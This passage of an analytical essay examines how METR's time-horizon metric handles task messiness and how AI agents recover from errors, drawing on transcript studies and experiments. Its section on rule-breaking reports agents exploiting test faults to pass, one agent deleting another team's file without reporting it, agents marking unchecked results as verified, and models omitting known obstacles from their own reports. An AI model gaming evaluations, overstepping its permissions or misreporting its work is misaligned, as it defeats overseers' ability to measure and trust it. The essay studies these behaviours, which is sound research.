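|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (9) | 1–2 | 5–8 |
| Scoring and coordination (4) | 0–1 | 4 |
| Other (3) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2–4 | 10–13 |

These scores are illustrative, and other raters might disagree with some of them. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, called subjectivity the biggest problem with such ratings in Daniel Filan's interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said one colleague would call none of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all and they come with explicit instructions. Outside such tests, Rein said, people often have to work out for themselves what needs doing, which accounts for a lot of the difficulty.

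The example also shows that the score tracks obstacles only loosely. Four of the migration's points come from scoring and coordination, and *munge_data* gets no point for the obstacle an agent is most likely to meet, guessing one of the rules wrong.

### What one extra point costs

Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness affects agents' success beyond the effect of task length. For each HCAST task, they calculated an excess success rate, which is the agents' actual success rate minus the rate predicted from the task's length. If agents pass a task 30% of the time and its length predicts 50%, the excess is −20 percentage points. They then fitted a straight line to the excess success rates plotted against messiness scores.

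The slope was −0.081, so each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points on average. R² was 0.251, so messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. Both versions of the paper report these figures. The caption of the messiness plot defines "excess success rate" as the observed success rate minus the predicted rate, so one extra point would lower a task's predicted rate of 50% to 42%. Another part of the paper's appendix uses the same term for that difference divided by the predicted rate, which would give 46%.

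A drop from 50% to 42% is considerable in terms of task length. For an agent whose success curve has a steepness of β = 0.6, as in the earlier example, making a task about one and a half times as long would cause the same drop. One extra messiness point therefore cuts that agent's horizon by nearly a third.

The regression slope measures how much more messiness hurts agents than it hurts people. Messy tasks take people longer, and the longer human time already lowers the predicted success rate. If messiness slowed people down exactly as much as it hindered agents, the slope would be zero. A time horizon therefore includes only the part of messiness's effect that adds to human time.

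Part of this additional drop in agents' success rate may arise because METR leaves failed human attempts out when it calculates task lengths. If people fail messy tasks more often, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and agents would fall below the predicted success rate even if messiness reduced their success no more than it reduced people's.

Kwa and colleagues identified another bias in their choice of factors. They picked features that they thought models at the time struggled with, so the list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They expected the list to overstate the penalty and to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. The penalty of 8 points per factor may therefore not apply to the models of 2026.

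The line also can't extend to tasks much messier than those in the suite. Raising the messiness score from the average of 3.2 to 12, the middle of the range for a research paper, would lower the success rate by 71 percentage points, which would put a 50% success rate below zero. If each added point of messiness instead had the same effect as making the task one and a half times as long, a four-hour horizon would shrink to about nine minutes or less. METR had no tasks messy enough to test either calculation.

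### Adding up unlike difficulties

The messiness score counts every factor as one point, whether it is the possibility of an irreversible mistake or a real-life source. Two tasks could therefore both score 4 for different reasons. One might have a changing workspace, allow irreversible mistakes, be hard to reset and make cause and effect hard to trace. The other might come from real work and have vague, partly human scoring. An agent might do well on the second and fail the first, but the regression treats them as equally messy. If each obstacle factor lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points and each of the others lowered it by 1, the average drop across an even mix would still be 8.

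Some factors also overlap, so one source of trouble can count twice. For example, irreversible mistakes are usually more likely in a workspace that the agent can't reset.

Another limitation of the suite matters more for external surprises. METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes or limit resources, and their environments are typically static. None involves other autonomous agents, although five require code that can withstand an adversary. A factor that almost no task has can contribute almost nothing to the slope, so the 8-point penalty mostly reflects factors that vary across the suite, such as information seeking, missing checks and novel situations. The regression includes too few tasks with changing environments to estimate how much they would hurt an agent's performance.

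Length and messiness are also hard to separate in this suite, because messier tasks tend to be longer and METR had very few short tasks with high messiness scores. The comparison at equal length therefore depends mainly on tasks in the middle of the length range. Barry points out in a note for METR that the measured horizon also depends heavily on which topics and levels of messiness happen to be common at each length, since about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. If the suite's eight-hour tasks were unusually tidy, agents would appear to have longer horizons.

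METR also ran a small experiment with a messier version of one task. In the original, the agent has to find a fact in a collection of research papers, and the question refers to "the AR report". For the messier version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless words, and told the agent only that one of the files contained the answer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24. By METR's usual curve, an agent should succeed less often on a task that takes people longer, but the success rate of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, rose from 34% to 50%.

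The reason was a wrong name in the original instructions, which used "AR report" for a document called the "ARA report". In many runs o1 searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. In the version without this phrase, it searched more broadly and found the document more often. The tidier task thus contained an external surprise, and o1 often failed to recover from it. METR made only about a hundred runs across the two versions, so the 16-point gap could be due to chance. It also changed the instructions and the file names together. But the transcripts make the cause of the failures fairly clear, and none of the 16 factors would have singled out this mismatch.

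### Lower success, similar progress

Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier half and followed each over time, because a constant penalty for messiness affects forecasts differently from a changing one. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks throughout, but there was no sign that progress on them had stalled or was much slower.

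A constant penalty and equal growth fit together easily if messiness divides the horizon by a fixed factor. Adding a messiness term to METR's curve gives

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta - c\,m\big)$$

where *m* is the number of points by which a task's messiness exceeds the average and *c* is the penalty per point. Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the horizon on tasks with that messiness:

$$\log h_m = \log h - \frac{c\,m}{\beta}$$

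As long as *c* and *β* don't change, the gap between the two horizons on a logarithmic scale stays the same as *h* grows. For example, suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon on average tasks and a 15-minute horizon on messier ones. Seven months later, after one doubling, the horizons are two hours on average tasks and 30 minutes on messier ones, so the horizon on messier tasks is still two doublings, or 14 months, behind.

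Such a delay matters much less than slower growth. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1's 39-minute horizon and a doubling time of 218 days, at which models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8. METR could therefore accept a sizeable penalty for messiness and still defend its trend.

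The evidence for equal growth is rough, though. Equal gains in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal growth in horizons. With β = 0.6, going from 5% to 45% takes about 4.6 doublings, while going from 50% to 90% takes about 3.7. Success on easy tasks also can't rise above 100%, which slows measured progress on the tidier half first. The samples are small too. The first suite had 97 HCAST tasks and 7 from RE-Bench, so dividing them by both length and messiness leaves an average of 26 tasks per group. Thomas Kwa conceded in his January 2026 note for METR that there are too few data for some analyses of subsets. According to the paper, these checks can detect large differences in trend, and progress could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate software engineering jobs.

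If the messier tasks contained more surprises, similar growth on both halves would be evidence that recovery is improving, or at least that some improvement isn't specific to tidy work. In the obstacle model from the previous section, better recovery lengthens the horizon by the same factor with or without extra surprises, whereas running into fewer obstacles helps less when surprises are added. This evidence is weak, because a high messiness score doesn't guarantee surprises and no task in the messier half scored above 8.

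### Ratings by a language model

A later attempt to explain which tasks agents find hard used factors more closely related to recovery. In June 2026, an analyst placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside METR's task environments with the same tools as an agent attempting the task. The model rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task on about 25 factors, most of them as present or absent.

Several of these factors concern what happens when a plan fails. A task counts as easy to reset if the agent can't reach any state that is hard to recover from. It counts as needing no backtracking if the agent probably won't have to replace a partly working solution with a fundamentally different one. Another factor is whether the task divides into subtasks that would each take an expert less than 5% of the total time. Others are whether the agent gets useful error messages and whether luck can decide the result.

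These ratings could have helped to show whether time-horizon measurements capture recovery from unexpected obstacles. If long horizons mainly reflected an ability to chain routine steps, agents should do unusually well on tasks that divide into short subtasks. They should also do unusually well on tasks without dead ends if they handled dead ends badly.

The analyst measured difficulty in much the same way as METR had. Each model's fitted time-horizon curve gave its expected success rate on each task, and the residual was the gap between expected and actual success. For example, a model expected to pass a task 70% of the time that passes only 40% has a residual of 30 points. The analyst averaged the residuals over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), then compared tasks with and without each factor using the correlation, the difference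 in average residuals, and how well the factor predicted whether a task was easier or harder than expected.

The results were mostly null. The three factors that the analyst had named in advance as the most promising all had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. One of the three factors covered tasks that are either very straightforward or allow steady improvement with known methods, where the score is easy to estimate, small gains earn credit and no backtracking is needed. In a wider set of factors, also chosen in advance, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction after a correction for testing many factors at once. Agents did somewhat better than expected on tasks they could solve by combining approaches they already knew, but this effect barely reached significance on one of the three measures.

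The analyst still believed that agents are much stronger on some kinds of software task than on others, and suggested several reasons why the ratings didn't show it:

- METR's suite covers a narrow range, mostly software tasks that a program can grade, so the differences might be larger outside it.
- Some definitions were vague, a yes-or-no rating loses detail, and the analyst had checked only a limited number of GPT-5.4's ratings.
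- The success rates contain noise. METR gives a run zero if the agent cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly, and errors in human completion times distort the expected rate.
- Some tasks depend on websites that have changed since people attempted them.

Changed websites are external surprises that no one planned, and neither set of ratings records them.

After reading transcripts and looking at results, the analyst guessed that agents do well when a task resembles their training or lets them make steady, measurable progress, and struggle when it requires a new idea. The ratings did little to support this guess.

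High success rates may also have hidden some effects. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of the suite's size, puts Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at 94% on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, no feature of a task can lower its success rate much, so these effects can be measured only on longer tasks. METR has few of those, although its January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

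The null result is compatible with METR's finding from a year earlier. METR used human ratings, added 16 factors together, which evens out some of the errors in each, and tested weaker models that failed more often. It also chose the factors with those models' weaknesses in mind. Newer agents may be better at messy tasks, or the later ratings may have been too noisy to detect a penalty that still exists. We can't tell which from either analysis. Wide intervals around an effect of easy resetting or backtracking would be consistent with agents recovering either well or badly.

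### The dispute over realism

Critics of the time horizon draw stronger conclusions from the messiness ratings than METR does. Witkin pointed out that no model in the 2025 paper passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argued that this should have been the paper's main result, because METR regards messiness as characteristic of real work. He also argued that the paper would then have attracted far less attention.

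Witkin's figure helps correct the idea that a one-hour horizon means competence at an hour of ordinary work. But it doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length, because messier tasks also tend to be longer. On messier tasks of less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points by May 2025, so it must have reached at least 40%. The regression is better evidence of a penalty for messiness, since it controls for task length. Even in the messier half, the highest messiness score is 8 points, so calling that half realistic gives METR's suite more credit than Witkin needs to give it to make his argument.

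The suite's tidiness is partly due to sensible test design. METR confirmed that people could do every task from the instructions given. In preparing TH1.1, it changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring functions contained errors or agents could easily exploit the scorer. Kwa and colleagues said they avoided tasks that a single mistake could ruin, partly because each failed attempt by a skilled person is expensive. These choices make the results easier to interpret. But an employee given confusing instructions has to ask questions or work out what the client meant, and a test that screens out such instructions can't measure how well an agent would do that.

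Another critic argues that any test a program can score has this problem. To write such a test, someone must know exactly what a correct solution looks like, and often how to measure progress towards it. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows this yet. AI companies can also train models directly on problems with a known scoring rule, so benchmarks tend to consist of the tasks on which training works best. The same critic questions whether the 16 factors represent real work, because real problems often require novel thoughts. The factor for novel situations covers unusual constraints, which are not quite the same as novel thoughts.

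Kwa accepts much of the argument about training. He wrote that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, so a benchmark avoids overstating real-world performance only if its designers build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. He lists missing context, poorly defined goals and messiness as separate ways real work differs from METR's tests. He still defends the long-run rate of growth on software and research tasks. A penalty that stays the same over time would not change that rate, so the critics need evidence that the penalty is growing, which the 2025 split does not provide.

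METR also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. A commenter at Transformer, which published Witkin's critique, rejected this kind of support, arguing that other benchmarks often rely on guessed task times, share the same lack of realism and attract heavy training by AI companies. If so, their errors would point the same way as METR's, and agreement between them would prove little. This is a fair objection to treating each benchmark as independent confirmation, but it shows only that these benchmarks couldn't reveal slower growth on messy work, not that such growth is slower.

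Witkin also worried that models had seen some solutions in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the first suite. In eleven of those groups, the tasks had public solutions, and in another ten, the tasks themselves were public. An agent that remembers a solution avoids the wrong turns a person would take, so success on these tasks is even weaker evidence of recovery than their human completion times suggest. But models may not have memorised the public material, and according to Barry's later note, only about 15% of the enlarged suite is public.

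More realistic tasks would not necessarily contain more surprises. For example, one real issue from METR's own code, where maintainers graded the solutions by hand, required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93, and three models failed it in about 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues thought the models knew the tools well enough but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. An agent can lack that context without anything unexpected happening, so this failure is weak evidence of how it reacts when a plan fails.

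Rein described a trade-off between simple tests, which isolate one skill, and realistic tasks, whose results are easier to relate to actual work. He leaned towards realism because AI systems are too inconsistent to explain well using narrow tests. When Filan asked whether METR would still use time horizons in two years, Rein guessed that it would, possibly with weights or multipliers for factors such as messiness. To estimate a multiplier for obstacles, METR would need tasks that differ in how many obstacles they contain but are otherwise similar, including some that score well above 8 for messiness.

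## Transcripts of agents that got stuck

Unlike messiness scores, which describe a task before an agent attempts it, a transcript records the commands an agent ran during one attempt, the results that came back and usually some of its written reasoning. Readers can therefore see which obstacles the agent met, including ones that nobody planned, and what it did next.

### METR's reading of 63 failed runs

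Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled failed runs by two OpenAI models, 31 by GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) and 32 by o1 (December 2024), and gave each run a single label. Both models are now outdated, so we can use the counts to see how agents changed between 2023 and 2024, but not to assess current agents.

| Failure type | What the agent did | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | made a plan that could not work, or picked unsuitable tools | 4 | 6 |
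| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | made a mistake at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up early | stopped partway with a nonsensical answer, or submitted a solution without checking it | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | kept doing something that made no progress, such as rerunning a command that produces an error | 12 | 2 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |

METR's claim that models had become better at adapting to mistakes relies on the fall from 12 to 2. The samples are small, but if both models' failures had the same mix of causes, a gap that wide would appear by chance in only about 1 in 400 such comparisons.

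However, failures in which the agent gave up doubled over the same period. Neither repeating a failed command nor giving up overcomes the obstacle, and the two categories together fell only from 20 of 31 failures (65%) to 18 of 32 (56%). This might suggest that agents had merely swapped one way of being stuck for another.

METR's figures are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often each model got stuck. Suppose each model attempts 100 tasks, and GPT-4 fails 80 of them while o1 fails 50. With the shares METR found, GPT-4 would repeat itself or give up on about 52 tasks and o1 on about 28. The number of stuck runs would nearly halve, while their share of failures would fall only from about 65% to 56%. Giving up alone would rise slightly, from about 21 tasks to 25. The two models' failures also come from different tasks. Because o1 solved more of the suite, the tasks it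 still failed were harder, which METR suggested as one reason it gave up so often. METR also suggested that the habit might be peculiar to o1.

"Giving up early" also includes agents that submitted an answer before looking at all the relevant code, and some of these may never have noticed a problem. Adding the two categories together therefore mixes agents that couldn't get past a visible obstacle with agents that didn't check for a silent error.

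A better reason to doubt METR's conclusion is that the two models ran on different scaffolds. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and its scaffold ran it. METR used a scaffold called Triframe for o1, because o1 had seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from the environment. In Triframe, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands based on the plan and three without using it, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the best average score. A model about to repeat a failed command has five alternatives, so the scaffold may account for some of the fall in repetition.

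METR also hired contractors to read all models' runs in five groups of tasks on which newer models had improved. Two runs on a small Python debugging task illustrate the improvement. GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place, tried many times to fix the resulting syntax error and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted code in the wrong place, and its repairs caused indentation errors and duplicate methods. After several attempts it abandoned the repairs and rewrote the whole file, which worked.

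Both agents had error messages showing that something was wrong. Agents did much worse without such feedback. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function using probes sparingly, and all the models often had trouble judging whether their solutions were correct. Agents also tended to assume that they already knew how to do a job. In one task they guessed the addresses of a web interface and opened the manual mentioned in the instructions only after those guesses produced errors. This is recovery in a sense, but an agent that read the manual first would have avoided the errors.

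### Long tasks and long runs

A long transcript doesn't necessarily come from a long task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches. Repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty.

Their main example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run was long in steps, with 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the agent never recovered and downloaded nothing.

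We can't judge how much an agent recovers from errors by counting its steps, because an agent that repairs ten errors and an agent that repeats one error ten times both take more steps than the task requires. Time horizons don't depend on step counts, since METR measures task length by how long the tasks take humans.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's length as the fewest effective actions that could complete it. By this definition, finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a website has a length of eight, however many actions an agent uses. They lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 transcripts from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, covering web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

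A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, including environment disturbance. In the database example for this category, someone renames the columns and the agent keeps writing queries for the old ones. In the web example, a page loads slowly behind a pop-up, and the agent acts on one person's profile, mistaking it for another's. The category also includes an agent that ignores a "permission denied" message and continues as if its command had worked. A count of environment disturbances would therefore combine external surprises that are hard to detect with clear error messages that the agent ignored.

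As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint stated at the start, came to dominate. These are again shares of the total, so they don't show that surprises matter less on long tasks. Environment disturbances could become more frequent per run and still make up a smaller share if planning errors increased faster. A run can also have several labels, for example when a forgotten constraint leads to a bad plan.

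The labels are fairly reliable, at least on the 40 transcripts that people checked. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed less with each other, at 0.61, so people who read the same transcript often disagree about why an agent failed.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

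Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents to find out whether the agents could have noticed their mistakes. Most of the teams were answering questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read the whole transcript. It recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure, whether anything in the transcript contradicted that mistake, and how the agents responded.

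The mistakes usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and stayed hidden for most of the remaining steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a similar pattern in *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 transcripts of coding agents. If the pattern is general, a longer task gives an early hidden mistake more time to affect later steps, but also gives the agent more chances to find it.

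In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify gyms noted that the distances to some of them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

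Noticing a problem often didn't help either. An agent or a checking tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response completely removed the mistake. Typically, a coordinating agent noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but the false belief that caused the loop remained, so the loop came back in another form.

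The complete absence of successful repairs reflects how Wang, Wen and colleagues chose which mistakes to record. They recorded the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any mistake the agents fully repaired. In 11 runs, the recorded mistake came later than the step that human annotators had earlier marked as decisive. In most of these, the human-marked step was a genuine error that the agents then repaired, before a different error caused the run to fail. The headline figures leave out these successful recoveries within failed runs.

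The study has other limits. No one has measured how well Claude's annotations agree with those of people using the same protocol, though its choice of step was within one step of the earlier human label in 52 of the 88 runs that could be compared. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents predate those collections. Only one of the 95 mistakes originated in the environment and seven in a faulty connection to a tool, so the study is informative about agents' own errors but provides almost no evidence about external surprises.

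In 26 of 58 runs by one of the systems, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run, so no agent could have recovered. In 25 of these runs, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original labellers blamed 21 of those 25 failures on an agent other than the coordinator, usually the one browsing the web. Anyone estimating a recovery rate from those labels would count runs ended by the filter as agents' failures to recover.

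Newer agents face more external surprises in XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 computer tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned web portal. It must work out the amount from messy receipts, find an employee detail in an earlier report and ask the user about an inconsistency. While it works, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. Other tasks send the agent emails or chat messages partway through to test whether it revises earlier decisions.

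The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available points. If completed tasks earned full marks, it averaged about 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. The same model scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take people about two minutes. On the longest workflows in the new set, completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

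XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual actions well but lost track of the task as a whole. They dropped constraints, missed information that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own errors. This low share is unlikely to mean that they made few errors or fixed them quickly, since they left four tasks in five unfinished. More checking might not have saved these runs, though, because an agent that rereads its own form for typing errors won't find out about an email it never opened.

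### When an agent gets past an obstacle by breaking the rules

Some agents that meet an obstacle look for a way around the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the test environment, instead of repeating themselves or giving up. Such an agent may have noticed the obstacle and changed its plan, but it hasn't recovered, because it didn't complete the task within the task's rules.

How a test scores these runs can affect the result more than everything else in the measurement. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) gives three estimates of the 50% time horizon of an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, all based on the same runs.

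| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the two estimates is about a year and a half of progress.

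None of the three ways to treat rule-breaking runs is clearly right. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times. It passes honestly twice, fails honestly once and breaks the rules three times. Its success rate is 33% if the rule-breaking runs count as failures, 67% if METR leaves them out and 83% if they count as successes, which measures how often the agent passes by any means. The best measure of its ability depends on how those three runs would have gone without the shortcut. If the agent took the shortcut only after honest attempts had failed, it would probably have failed all three, and 33% is about right. If it took the shortcut without trying the task, the three runs are little evidence of whether it could have done the work, and 67% may be closer.

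Transcripts show whether an agent made an honest attempt before breaking the rules, but METR's published summary doesn't divide the runs this way. Leaving out runs also fails when an agent breaks the rules in every attempt at a task, because no data remains for that task. This happened with several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the middle estimate has a very wide interval.

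METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend led METR to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, so it did not believe the 270-hour figure. But the standard figure of 11.3 hours isn't neutral either, since it is calculated by assuming that the agent could not do any task on which it took a shortcut.

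The detected rate of rule-breaking was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR thinks such rates also depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task. If so, changing the instructions could move the measured horizon by days even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

Models now differ widely in how often they game the system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of test scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These scenarios are not METR's tasks, and Gray Swan defines gaming more broadly than METR does. One agent that was asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it. Still, a comparison of two models' horizons could mostly reflect how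 often each one takes shortcuts.

Detection matters as much as scoring, because a shortcut that nobody notices counts as a success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual searches to find suspicious runs for its reviewers. Weco AI's *SpecBench* (2026) instead compares scores on two sets of tests, so it doesn't depend on reading transcripts. The agent can see one set while it works, and these tests check each feature of a program separately. A hidden set checks the features in combination. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the agent worked towards the visible tests and neglected the program's purpose. However, an honest agent that built every feature correctly but overlooked how they interact could also show a gap, so the gap can't distinguish a shortcut from an ordinary silent error.

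### What can be learned from reading transcripts

Transcripts can show that agents make a particular kind of recovery. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote its file, it showed that by 2024 an agent could drop a failing approach and finish the job. Transcripts can also reveal causes of failure that no score would record, such as the content-filter crashes. Estimating how often agents recover is harder, mainly because researchers tend to read the runs that failed.

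Counting obstacles only in failed runs understates how often agents recover, because failed runs contain more than their share of the obstacles that agents don't overcome. In the obstacle model, hypothetical agent A overcomes 90% of its obstacles and agent B overcomes 50%, and both have a horizon of about 3.5 hours. If they attempted tasks of that length and every run continued to the end, the failed runs alone would show A overcoming 82% of its obstacles and B only 33%. METR's failure counts understate recovery even more, because a single label for the cause of failure leaves out every repair the agent made along the way.

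Reading only failed runs may also exaggerate the harm done by ignoring evidence. An annotator who knows a run failed will look for a clue the agent should have acted on. Agents may have ignored just as many contradictions in successful runs without harm. Wang, Wen and colleagues would have to apply their protocol to successful runs to find out.

An agent's own report can't replace the full transcript, because it may leave out obstacles the agent knew about. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found both GPT-6.2 models more likely to do this than GPT-6 Astra. A company that counted obstacles from such reports might conclude that its agents were running into fewer of them.

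Even a complete transcript doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the problem was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated the mistake. They describe these as judgements, since nobody reran the agents to check.

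We also can't use ordinary transcripts to compare how well two agents recover, because each agent runs into different obstacles. On one of METR's file-editing tasks, GPT-4o sometimes struggled to write a script line by line, while o1-preview consistently edited the files without trouble. The o1-preview runs are better, but they contain no mistakes to repair, so we can't learn from them what o1-preview would have done with GPT-4o's half-written script.

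## Experiments that put agents in damaged or changed situations

To compare how well agents recover, researchers have to control which obstacles the agents meet. Some plant wrong answers in an agent's history, or start the agent in a workspace left behind by a failed run. Others put agents in a simulated world where things keep going wrong. A test with no obstacles is a useful starting point because it measures how far an agent can get just by chaining steps.

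### Chaining steps with nothing to discover

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires only execution. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the correct totals after the two words are 12 and −18. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary has all the knowledge needed, so the model has nothing to decide or find out.

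Each step consists of one lookup and one addition. Sinha and colleagues recorded the step at which the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50%. They call this the horizon length, but it is measured in steps rather than human working time.

When models answered without reasoning first, nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step wouldn't reach that failure rate until about turn 69. Larger models went longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even though they were hardly better at the first step, so success on a single step doesn't predict how long a chain of steps a model can manage.

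Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. In a second test, the model received all the words at once, and the researchers searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six words. Among 2025 models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

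If GPT-5 corrected none of its errors, it made only about one in 9,750 steps, far fewer than the one in 1,400 allowed in the earlier 1,000-step example. So a model can complete very long chains through accuracy alone, at least when each step is this easy. But the test scored only the final sum, so GPT-5 may also have caught some errors while reasoning.

### How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per turn fell as a run went on. The cause could have been the growing amount of text in the model's context or the model's own mistakes in that text. To separate the two, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

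Both causes mattered. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the history contained more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if their history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

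Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes on Qwen3's later accuracy. At turn 100, versions trained to reason were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the mistakes had no influence.

The experiment shows that reasoning keeps mistakes from spreading, but not that reasoning models recover by going back to repair them. The accuracy measure doesn't depend on whether the total was correct before the turn began, so a model that adds the right number to a wrong total counts as accurate.

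Sinha and colleagues came closer to testing repair when they told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context window and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved. They overthought the checks and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when redoing the sum. Deleting older turns from the context worked better, but this only works in tasks where the old turns no longer matter.

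Self-conditioning could make the hazard rate rise during a task. But Zhao found signs of a rising hazard mainly in the strongest models, which do reason before acting. Either their hazard rises for some other reason, or reasoning protects less well against self-conditioning in realistic work than in arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. For this they used a loose definition, which included agents that repeated an ineffective action or misjudged their own progress.

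### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, directly tested error repair by computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and in some cases a command line. Many earlier tests inserted artificial errors, but these tend to be misplaced clicks that are immediately visible, so Hu and colleagues used errors from agents' own failed runs. They built the test in four steps.

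1. They joined tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark set on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, so that the result of one task feeds into the next. A typical workflow combines three tasks. A program carries out each workflow first and records the correct value at every stage.
2. Six agents attempted the workflows and failed 619 times. For each failure, the researchers compared the run with the recorded values to find the root cause. This is the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task.
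3. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each run contained only one.
4. The researchers replayed the run up to the root cause, or up to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps beyond it, and handed control back to the agent.

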